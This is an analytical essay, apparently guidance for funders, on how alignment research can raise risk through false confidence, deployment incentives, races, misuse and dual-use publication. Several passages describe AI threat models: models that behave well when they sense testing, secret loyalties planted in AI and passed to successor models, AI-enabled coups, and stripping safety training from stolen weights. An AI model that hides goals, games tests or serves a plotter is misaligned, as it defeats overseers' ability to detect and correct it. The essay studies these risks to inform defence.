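An alignment project can make a system safer and still increase the overall risk if it creates false confidence. Suppose a system has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and an outside inspection would halve this to 2%. An alignment project then lowers the risk before inspection from 4% to 3%. If the inspection still goes ahead, the risk falls to 1.5%. If the regulator cancels the inspection because of the project's success, the risk stays at 3%, which is higher than the 2% without the project. The project reduces risk on average only if the chance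 of cancellation is below one in three.

### Was Bing's failure useful?

Guest and colleagues apply this reasoning to Microsoft's misbehaving Bing chatbot. They think Microsoft could have used existing methods to make it behave better, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. Those methods might not have worked on more capable systems, and a well-behaved Bing might have reassured people too much. Instead, the public learned about alignment problems from a chatbot that did little harm.

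This view is reasonable for one episode but a poor basis for policy. Nobody has measured how much the publicity changed what companies or governments did. Microsoft's limit on the length of conversations made the symptoms rarer without showing why they had occurred. Christiano's case for building RLHF before tackling its subtler failures also counts against the view, since crude faults in a chatbot mostly give engineers a reason to fix them.

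The argument is more useful for distinguishing methods that remove a fault from methods that only hide it. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A funder doesn't need to leave chatbots misbehaving as a warning, but should be reluctant to pay for work that would hide the misbehavior without fixing its cause.

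In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika were less worried about false confidence because many companies had no safety team, and so had little to be falsely confident about. They expected to need more caution later. The leading companies now publish a good deal of safety research, so that reason for worrying less no longer applies.

### Keeping confidence in line with the evidence

Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors, as well as the developer, assess high-risk systems. An audit helps only if it could reveal a serious hidden fault, such as a model behaving well because it detects that it is probably being tested. Auditors therefore need tests that the developer hasn't used to train the model. Taylor and colleagues distinguish auditing a model before release from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A grant for auditing does little for the other two, so a funder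 should know which of the three a project would improve.

Guest and colleagues also want outside experts, perhaps working for governments, to assess companies' claims about safety research and publish their conclusions. The experts should be willing to praise good work even by a company whose general conduct worries them, because otherwise companies gain nothing by doing the research properly.

Stating the limits of a result takes almost no effort. Guest and colleagues want researchers to name the hazards they have addressed and say whether they expect the method to work on more capable systems. In their hypothetical example, a developer trains a model not to advise on using viruses as weapons, and officials don't realise that it will still advise on other pathogens. One sentence in the announcement would prevent the mistake. A funder can make such a statement a condition of the grant, both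 in the technical paper and in the summary that journalists and officials will read.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer the information. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2026 AI Index figures showing that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

Some mistakes will still get through, so developers need to be able to change or withdraw a system after releasing it. They can do this if customers reach the model through the company's servers, but they can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The company also has to be willing to withdraw the model. Microsoft could drop Tay easily because nobody depended on it, but a company whose model runs its customers' payments or hospital records will hesitate. Before release, it can agree with those customers on what evidence would lead it to shut the model down and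 what they would use instead.

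## Ask who will deploy the system and for what

Bad releases can also happen without the mistakes about safety described so far. A developer may know exactly how dangerous its system is and still gain by releasing it, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Some people also want a system in order to do harm, and making it more obedient helps them.

### The dangerous valley

Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by deploying a system and lose $20 billion if the system caused a catastrophe. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the developer's expected gain in billions is 10 − 20p, so it deploys whenever p is below 50%. Society as a whole would gain $30 billion from the system and lose $1,000 billion in a catastrophe, so its expected gain is 30 − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below 3%. If p is between 3% and 50%, the developer expects to profit from a release that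 makes society worse off on average.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain | Does it deploy? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$2 billion | No | 0 |
| 20% | $6 billion | Yes | −$170 billion |
| 2% | $9.6 billion | Yes | $10 billion |

An alignment project that cuts the risk from 60% to 20% makes the system safer but costs society $170 billion. Guest and colleagues call the range in between the "dangerous valley".

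The project causes this harm only because it changes the developer's decision. If the risk had started at 40%, the developer would have deployed the system even without the project, at an expected cost to society of $370 billion, and cutting the risk to 20% would have saved $200 billion. So a funder needs to know whether danger is keeping the system off the market. Often it isn't, since companies release many systems whose risks nobody has measured well.

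Suppose danger is the obstacle to deployment, and the project might cut the risk to 2% or might stall at 20%. It then needs about a 94% chance of reaching 2% to break even, which is more than most researchers can promise. But once a system is at 20%, getting it to 2% is worth $180 billion to society and only $3.6 billion to the developer, so the developer won't pay for that work if it costs $5 billion. A funder who takes the valley seriously therefore has a strong reason to pay for it, and little reason to avoid alignment work in general.

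The example treats deployment as a single yes-or-no choice, but developers can also release a system to a few customers or hold it back while they improve it. Christiano's objection to Critch's fixed bar for reliability applies here too. But the example is too optimistic in one respect, because a very capable system could do damage during training or limited use, as Guest and colleagues point out. A developer can therefore enter the valley when it decides to start a training run.

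Projects that fix everyday failures but not rare disasters seem most likely to cause the problem. Everyday failures drive customers away, so a system without them looks ready to sell.

### What would remove the valley

The developer's threshold is its gain divided by its loss, so a law can lower the threshold by changing either number. Liability raises the loss. Lowering the threshold from 50% to society's 3% would require raising the developer's loss from $20 billion to about $333 billion. Few companies could pay that, and a company can't lose more than it has, so liability alone probably leaves part of the valley in place. Compulsory insurance of the kind Trout recommends would help to the extent that insurers can cover such sums.

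Guest and colleagues also suggest a windfall clause, under which developers give away profits above some very high level, lowering their gain. In the example, the developer would have to give up 94% of its gain to reach the 3% threshold, which no company would do voluntarily, but a smaller share combined with more liability would narrow the valley from both ends. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the idea in a model where firms compete to build transformative AI. Each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which pushes the others to do the same. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster.

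Under licensing, by contrast, a regulator can forbid the release however much the developer stands to gain. This removes the valley completely if the regulator can tell a 2% risk from a 4% one and cares about the public's losses, but neither condition is guaranteed. Guest and colleagues expect governments to have better incentives than companies, but they warn that regulators can end up in the valley too. A government that badly wants to beat a foreign rival might accept a risk that its citizens would refuse.

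The chance of a release also rises with the number of developers. If five companies hold systems in the valley and each has a 10% chance of releasing one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. This is why Guest and colleagues want stronger security around the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can release the system without the developer's agreement.

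### Do people take more risk when they are protected?

The valley is a case of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a risky act has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes this from moral hazard, where people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. The developer in the example has both reasons to deploy.

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from studies of driving. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring safer cars had not reduced deaths, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis in the same fleet without them. Later studies found less compensation. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that NASCAR racers drove more recklessly as their cars became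 safer, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that greater use of seat belts in the United States saved lives, and found no evidence that belts make people drive carelessly.

So people usually respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, which cancels part of the gain but not all of it. There are two reasons to expect a larger effect with AI. First, a developer bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, whereas drivers risk their own lives. Second, a company deciding on a release works out how much more risk it can take with better safety measures, a calculation most drivers don't make when they get better brakes.

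### What models of AI races add

Rivalry could make the effect even larger, because one competitor's decision to take a risk puts pressure on the others. Stafford and colleagues model two hostile states that each want to be first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up each round. A state can wait, or use the most powerful version it knows how to build ("full" use). At level 2 it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, which gives states a reason to wait. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and e if its rival wins the race. The paper calls e "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the two states fear each other's victory.

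In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and each cautious use at level 2 carries a 5% risk of disaster. What the states do depends on the risk of full use:

- Above about 20%, neither uses the technology while the gap lasts. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both would go to full use if they drew level.
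- Below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have.

With these settings, the model gives an overall chance of disaster of about 4% when full use carries a 22% risk. If safety research cuts that risk to 16%, the overall chance rises to about 17%, because both states stop holding back. If research cuts the risk to 8%, the overall chance is still about 9%. These figures assume the two states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that neither would want to abandon.

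Once both states always choose full use, any further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. States that are more hostile to each other reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help between them than between moderate rivals, although their races are more dangerous to begin with. Reducing hostility never raises the risk in this model.

Gan finds a milder effect. In his model of three racing companies, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if no company changed its speed. But the companies respond by putting 61% of their computing into capabilities research instead of 50%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Their response cancels about a quarter of the gain, and up to a third for larger improvements.

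The difference probably comes from the choices each model gives the competitors. The companies in Gan's model can adjust their speed gradually, while the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* have at most three options, so a small change in safety can move them from caution to full use. Neither model's numbers come from observed behaviour. Gan's model is the better guide to gradual choices, such as how to divide a budget, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* is the better guide to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as fielding an autonomous weapon.

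*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that the kind of safety progress matters too. In its two-firm model, the firms can sustain mutual restraint under a wider range of conditions if the safety threshold rises faster. Research that lets people safely handle more capable systems would be an example of this kind of progress. Lowering the danger beyond the threshold makes restraint harder to sustain, and when the danger is low enough, the firms only race. Research that merely makes exceeding the threshold less deadly would therefore weaken the fear that holds both firms back, though a race that exceeded it by a given amount would be less likely to end in disaster.

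A competitor's position also affects how much risk it takes. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard with a real chance of winning gambles if it dreads defeat and becomes more careful when it catches up, while a laggard with no hope of winning doesn't gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which unsafe development was faster, and falling behind led players to develop less safely. Each player's risks affected only that player, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a gamble might also ruin their rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead can decide the winner.

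### Does safety research hold back the careful?

Some people who favour policy work over technical research argue that safety research without regulation makes things worse. They expect careful companies to adopt the new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them, pull ahead and build the most powerful systems.

The first is that companies with better AI improve it faster. This is plausible, since better models attract investors and help with research, but nobody has measured the advantage. Companies that are behind can also copy ideas, which helps them keep up.

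The second premise is that careful companies develop AI more slowly. Safety research by itself causes little delay. In Gan's model, a developer that moves five percentage points of its computing from capabilities research to safety finishes an 18-month takeoff period less than three weeks late. Failed safety tests could cause a much longer delay, because the company may have to find the fault and retrain the model. Refusing a customer could also set a company back much more than safety research does. Anthropic says that its dispute with the Pentagon, described below, has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But leading companies with quite different attitudes to safety have so far had models of similar ability, so these setbacks have not yet determined which company leads.

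The third is that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Few people would dispute this for two companies with equally capable systems. But a capable company that is behind and afraid of losing may take the biggest risks, so it doesn't follow that the careful company should lead no matter what.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that only careful companies will adopt new safeguards, and that premise depends on what the research produces. A study showing that developers ought to run another month of tests will mainly slow down the companies that listen. A method that makes existing tests more efficient has the opposite effect. Suppose a careful company uses 10% of its computing on a safeguard and a reckless one uses none. Halving the computing the safeguard needs frees 5% of the careful company's total, but it doesn't help the reckless company unless the reduction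 leads it to adopt the safeguard too. Reckless companies also have reason to adopt safety methods that improve the product, as RLHF did.

Formal models give the argument only partial support. In Gan's model of three companies, when one almost stops capabilities research, the other two cut the share of their computing they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. When the prize for winning is small relative to what each company would keep anyway, modest restraint by one makes the others speed up.

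*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising a slightly more careful one can often do harm. Under many conditions it is better to subsidise the less careful developer, because the more careful one won't give up as much safety to keep pace. This applies to developers that want performance and value safety only because a disaster would destroy their returns.

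The argument is a good reason not to rely on companies adopting expensive safeguards voluntarily, but a weak reason to move all funding out of technical research, since regulators can't enforce a test that nobody has invented. A funder supporting a costly safeguard could ask who would make reckless companies use it, and could help fund that work too.

Voluntary agreements are a partial solution. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls, a team that checks these controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. If they all comply, careful companies will no longer bear those costs alone. But the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects the race to continue as before. In his model, even if every company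 raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing, they would race harder and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on speed.

### When the person in charge is the danger

The examples so far involve a developer that is selfish or hurried but doesn't want a catastrophe. In the bad principal problem, whoever the system obeys intends to misuse it. A chatbot that is well aligned with its developer will refuse to help a customer build a weapon, because the developer doesn't want it to help. If the developer, or a government that controls the developer, wants the weapon, the same alignment will make the chatbot help build it.

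Alignment helps a malicious principal by making the system do more of what the principal wants and by making it less likely to cause an accident that hurts the principal. For example, a dictator who can't trust a surveillance system to leave the ruling family alone may not install it.

A person can also become the principal by getting hold of a model's weights. Guest and colleagues cite 2023 work in which researchers largely removed a large language model's safety training with ordinary computers and a few hundred dollars. They therefore think keeping malicious people away from existing models matters more than stopping them from building their own, which took great expertise and tens of millions of dollars at the time.

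Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of aligned AI as a catastrophic risk separate from AI that escapes control. The two risks rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one doesn't rule out the other. Progress on alignment can also shift some of the danger from loss of control to misuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that powerful AI escapes control and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance that whoever controls it does something equally terrible. The total risk is 10% + 90% × 5%, or 14.5%. Research that cuts the chance of escape to 4% lowers the total to 8.8%, although the risk of misuse rises from 4.5% to 4.8% because somebody is more likely to be in control.

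On these numbers, the bad principal problem is a weak argument against alignment research as a whole. It is much stronger when nobody would deploy the system unless it were aligned. If a secret police force would never use an AI it couldn't trust, for example, then making that AI trustworthy creates all of the risk from the police using it.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The most detailed study of the extreme case is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize a country has needed the cooperation of many other people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. AI that does their work could remove this check, and the report describes three ways this might happen.

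- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A head of state might do this in the army, or a chief executive in a company.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. If those systems then help to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole access to abilities that matter in a coup, such as planning, hacking or designing weapons, because AI inside one company has advanced far beyond what others can use.

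All three depend on AI that reliably does what its principal wants. A plotter would hesitate to use an army of machines that might turn on its owner. In that sense, the danger depends on alignment research succeeding. The report gives no measured probability that anyone would attempt such a plot.

Some of the same research also helps defend against this threat. An auditor who can find a goal a model acquired by accident has a fair chance of finding one an insider planted deliberately, although the insider may know the auditor's methods. Work on detecting hidden goals therefore seems a better defence against insiders than work on making agents more obedient, even if both work equally well against accidents.

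### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies and governments already quarrel over who decides how a government may use a company's AI. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own machines.

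A larger dispute followed in the United States. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered it removed within 180 days.

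The courts have disagreed about this. Hegseth had used two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

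The government and Anthropic each treated the other as the unreliable principal. The government's lawyer said there was a real prospect that Anthropic would add new prohibitions later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that the government could decline to buy the model if it didn't trust it. Outside court, the company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

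Both positions raise concerns. "Any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and lawmakers wrote most surveillance law before one system could read everybody's messages. But voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and an army has reason to worry about a supplier that can change the rules. One company's refusal also doesn't determine what the government does. 3DTested reported that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to deploy its models on the military's classified network.

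The dispute shows funders that control of an AI system can pass to someone else after the research is finished. A team that makes Claude more obedient today is also making it more obedient to whoever sets its terms of use in two years, which might be Anthropic, a court or a ministry.

### Limiting who has powerful AI

The simplest remedy for both problems is to let fewer people build or obtain the most powerful systems. Governments could license developers, control access to very large computing clusters and require strong security for model weights. Companies can let customers use a model through a website without releasing the weights, which lets them watch for abuse and cut off users responsible for it. Guest and colleagues favour all of these measures, at least for the most dangerous systems.

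Economic models also suggest that firms race less when there are fewer of them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects that succeeding would leave it worse off. In Gan's model, going from three companies to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. A public project that put safety first might also help.

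Neither of the economists' models includes the danger from the companies that remain, which makes it easier to overlook. If two companies control the most powerful AI in the world, their chief executives have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about, and a government needs to take over only those two companies to control that AI. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that limits on computing could concentrate power, but they don't say how to weigh this against the benefits. A merger that cut the risk of catastrophe from racing by five percentage points and raised the risk of a seizure of power by one would be worth having if the two outcomes were about equally bad, but nobody can estimate either number well.

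An international agreement might limit dangerous AI development without leaving everything to the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain like the one behind civilian nuclear power, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being ahead are large, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is moderate.

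### Safeguards inside the organisation

If only a few organisations will have the most powerful AI, it matters a great deal how many people inside them must agree before anyone can use it for something drastic. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers publish rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, train their models to follow those rules even when the developer's own leaders order otherwise, and have outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. They also want several groups, rather than a single office, to have access to the models' strongest abilities, and governments to buy AI from more than one supplier.

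A company could start by recording every instruction to its internal models in a log that the chief executive can't alter and that a board member or outside auditor can read. A plot would then need more accomplices. The White House accord requires both an outside auditor and a board committee, which could review the log. As Gan describes it, though, the accord's controls concern what the models can do and how well aligned they are, with cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats as the examples. An auditor hired to check for those risks might not ask whether the company's own leaders could misuse a model.

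These safeguards also shift power, because whoever writes the rule for which orders an AI soldier must refuse gains a veto over the army. Hegseth's department objected to Anthropic for roughly this reason. The objection is stronger when a company writes the rule alone and can change it quickly than when a legislature writes it in public and several bodies can check that the model follows it.

Funders can help a little by choosing projects whose value depends much less on who ends up in charge. Tamper-proof logs and tests for hidden loyalties are examples, because they are of little use to someone plotting to seize power and may get in the way. A method for making agents carry out long orders without asking questions is as useful to a plotter as to anyone else. When an applicant proposes that kind of work, the funder can ask who will own the resulting system, who can change its instructions,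 and who would find out if they were changed.

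## Decide what to publish and with whom to share it

Researchers rarely control who ends up using their work, but they have the most say just before they publish it. At that point they can choose how much to release, to whom and when. This choice matters most for dual-use findings, which help people both reduce risk and build more capable AI.

| Choice | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
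| Publish in full | Anyone can check, repeat and extend the work, and recruits and funders notice the team | Capabilities researchers read it too, and nobody can take it back |
| Publish the result without the method | Others learn what is possible but have to work to copy it | Outsiders can't replicate the result or find mistakes in it |
| Share with selected groups | The people who most need the finding get it and can criticise it | Newcomers and less connected researchers miss out, and secrets leak |
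| Delay | The team has time to prepare a safeguard or judge the danger | Others duplicate the work, and safety researchers have to wait too |
| Withhold | The finding spreads as slowly as possible | The team gets almost no outside criticism and has little to show recruits or donors |

A team can also publish some parts of a finding and withhold others. As Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, each part helps different people. Code mainly helps less skilled users, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. A model's weights mainly help people who can't afford to train their own. Withholding code and weights may stop a petty fraudster, but a leading AI company often needs only the idea. If the idea is already public, learning that another team uses it may be enough. Conjecture wants its staff to hide their use of an already published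 technique for training networks faster, because the news would draw attention to the technique.

Delaying publication holds a finding back by less than the full delay, on average, because someone else may make the same discovery first. If others would take an average of T months to make it, with the same chance of success each month, a delay of d months holds the finding back by an average of T(1 − e^(−d/T)) months. If T is 12, a six-month delay holds it back by 4.7 months and a two-year delay by 10.4. Delay makes the most sense when the team has something to finish in the meantime, such as a fix for a fault in its own system.

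### When publication helps defenders

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. AI researchers borrowed the practice and the arguments for it in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to write fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that such restrictions are futile.

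Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison holds. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. It helps defenders when they didn't already know about the problem, a good fix exists and people can install it easily. Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. But in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

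Much AI misuse, like the problem with the locks, exploits a weakness that is hard to fix. Criminals have used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, and nobody can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detectors are of limited help because attackers can use them to select the fakes that escape detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

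Their paper is mainly about deliberate attacks, but similar questions apply when a company uses a finding to build more capable AI carelessly. A patch can't restore the time lost to faster development, so the case for publishing such a finding depends on how much it helps safety research.

### Two organisations that chose secrecy

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the institute was trying to clear up basic confusions about goals and optimisation, and that he couldn't predict where success would lead. The results might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, or probability theory, which eventually helped people build image classifiers.

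Soares also reported that researchers were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They thought more freely at closed retreats, where they could have an idea first and worry about publishing it later. He didn't think many outsiders would benefit from half-formed ideas that took a long time to explain. But he expected that keeping research private would make it substantially harder to recruit, get feedback, collaborate and raise funds.

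Two years later the main research programme had "largely failed", according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Money doesn't seem to have been the problem, since MIRI received about $6.4 million that year and felt no need for a formal fundraiser. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he didn't mention secrecy, so the episode doesn't show that secrecy ruined the research. But outsiders who never saw the work can't tell which of his explanations is right, so they can learn little from the failure.

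Conjecture wanted other organisations to be able to copy its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which covers information that could speed up the arrival of very powerful AI. The policy sorts projects into three levels. Only named people may know about a secret project, only named groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. To make a private project public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree.

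The policy restricts secrets to a few people because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%.

Conjecture admits in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that by November 2022 no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy. Companies were releasing more capable models as fast as ever. Conjecture kept its policy but decided to publish its harmless work sooner and with less polish. It had found that interpretability researchers had learned a lot from short experiments that nobody had written up. A strict rule for a few dangerous findings seems compatible with much more openness about everything else.

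### Should interpretability researchers publish?

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) consider publication good by default, because alignment probably needs many people to build on one another's work. But they expect interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety. Its small effect on capabilities so far might only mean that it hasn't worked very well yet.

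One recommendation is to share more dangerous work with fewer people. A team can show a private document to a few trusted people, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put a paper online, or present it at a large conference. Fundamental insights into how networks work need the most caution. Methods for detecting something inside a model need less, and another example of a known mechanism needs very little. A team's record of harmless papers is little reassurance about a more important one, because a few findings have most of the impact.

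Hobbhahn and Chan also say that researchers should keep some tests for deception secret, so that developers can't train models to pass them.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed an opinion to the post, thinks choosing the right project matters more than deciding whether to publish it. He thinks most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. Steiner agrees, and thinks unpublished research has only niche uses because secrets quickly lose their value. One good reason to keep research private is that the team learned something midway that makes the project look more dangerous than it did at the start.

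Secrecy has bigger drawbacks when the research produces tools. A commenter on the post quoted the writer 1a3orn, who argued that software improves through thousands of small changes by its users. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Another commenter replied that understanding the parts of a very capable system doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. That is true, but it is an objection to relying on the tools, and keeping them secret wouldn't improve them.

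### Channels for restricted sharing in 2026

Soares would like a large interpretability community that shares freely among its members, tells outsiders nothing and promises not to use its findings to advance capabilities. He admits that this would take "magic coordination powers". A commenter asked how sharing within a trusted circle would work across organisations, and a supporter of the idea had no better answer than to keep research within a single group.

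Companies have since built a channel for a different purpose through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as those useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

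The three categories have no obvious place for a dual-use alignment finding. The Forum would also be a poor channel for a finding whose main danger is speeding up AI, because sharing it there would give it to six companies well placed to use it. The Forum is much better suited to sharing a new jailbreak, since its members have to fix it.

A government institute has less reason to exploit such a finding. Guest and colleagues noted in 2023 that Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had expressed some intention to help people share information this way. They warned that restricted sharing would often be inappropriate, because it makes a finding harder to check and build on. There seems to be no public example of the institute or the Forum passing on a dual-use alignment finding, though either might have done so confidentially. A team that wants restricted sharing today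 will probably have to arrange it privately.

### One group can undo everyone else's restraint

Suppose ten groups independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the finding will probably be published. The group that publishes it will be the one that most underestimates the danger.

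Outside review helps. If each group needs two of three independent reviewers to approve publication, and each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of the time, a group's chance of wrongly publishing falls to 2.8%. The chance that at least one of the ten groups does so falls from 65% to 25%. The improvement will be smaller if the reviewers share blind spots, as people from one small field often do.

*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes the stricter rule that researchers shouldn't release anything that colleagues with a different view of AI risk consider dangerous, even if the researchers themselves disagree. Otherwise, each group will publish information that only the others consider dangerous, or the groups will stop talking to one another. But this rule lets the most worried group block everyone else's publications, so letting a majority of reviewers decide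 seems better.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The chance that a careless company will make the discovery independently is still relevant to that decision, because restraint among safety researchers can't prevent that.

Researchers gain credit by publishing, which makes it hard for them to judge fairly whether their own results should be published. Rules help most if the team writes them before the experiment, when nobody knows which result they will want to announce. Conjecture's policy sets a project's level of secrecy at the start, so it has this advantage even though its stated purpose is to prevent leaks. A funder can make a similar plan part of the grant's terms. Bias can also favor secrecy. A company may call a finding dangerous because it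 is embarrassing or worth money, so reviewers should see decisions to withhold as well as decisions to publish.

### A worked case

Suppose a university team builds a detector that catches a language model withholding information from its user. The team also works out the mechanism behind this behaviour and notices that the mechanism needs only a small part of the model's attention calculations. A model that skipped the rest might run faster, so the finding could inspire a new architecture, as earlier interpretability work helped to inspire Hyena.

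Auditors could use the detector, which reveals little about how to build a faster model. AI companies could use the mechanism to try the new design. Most such designs stop helping in large models, though *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements. The team would do better to ask an independent expert whether the design would work than to test it by building the faster model, because companies would learn more from a successful test than from the expert's guess.

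**How soon would others find it?** The team can't assume that thousands of other researchers are about to find the faster design. Steiner counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at a major 2022 conference. He guessed that a safety researcher in such an area has about ten effective competitors working on the problems that matter for very powerful AI. Suppose companies would take 12 months on average to find the design, or nine if they could study the detector.

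**Who needs the mechanism for safety research?** Suppose publishing the detector is worth 30 days of safety research by the whole field. Publishing the mechanism too would add 20 days, and sharing it with only ten selected researchers instead would add 10.

If the design made AI progress 1% faster, having it 12 months early would bring powerful AI forward by 3.65 days. Suppose again that losing a day does as much harm as 20 days of safety research do good. Those 3.65 days would then cancel out the benefit of 73 days of research. Publishing only the detector gives companies the design three months early, which would cancel out the benefit of about 18 days of research.

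| Choice | Gain | Loss | Net, in days of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 50 | 73 | −23 |
| Publish the detector and share the mechanism with ten people | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle choice is best only if the ten people can keep a secret. If each has a 99% chance of keeping it, the expected value of this choice falls to about 18 days. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to about 4 days, because there is a 40% chance that somebody leaks the mechanism.

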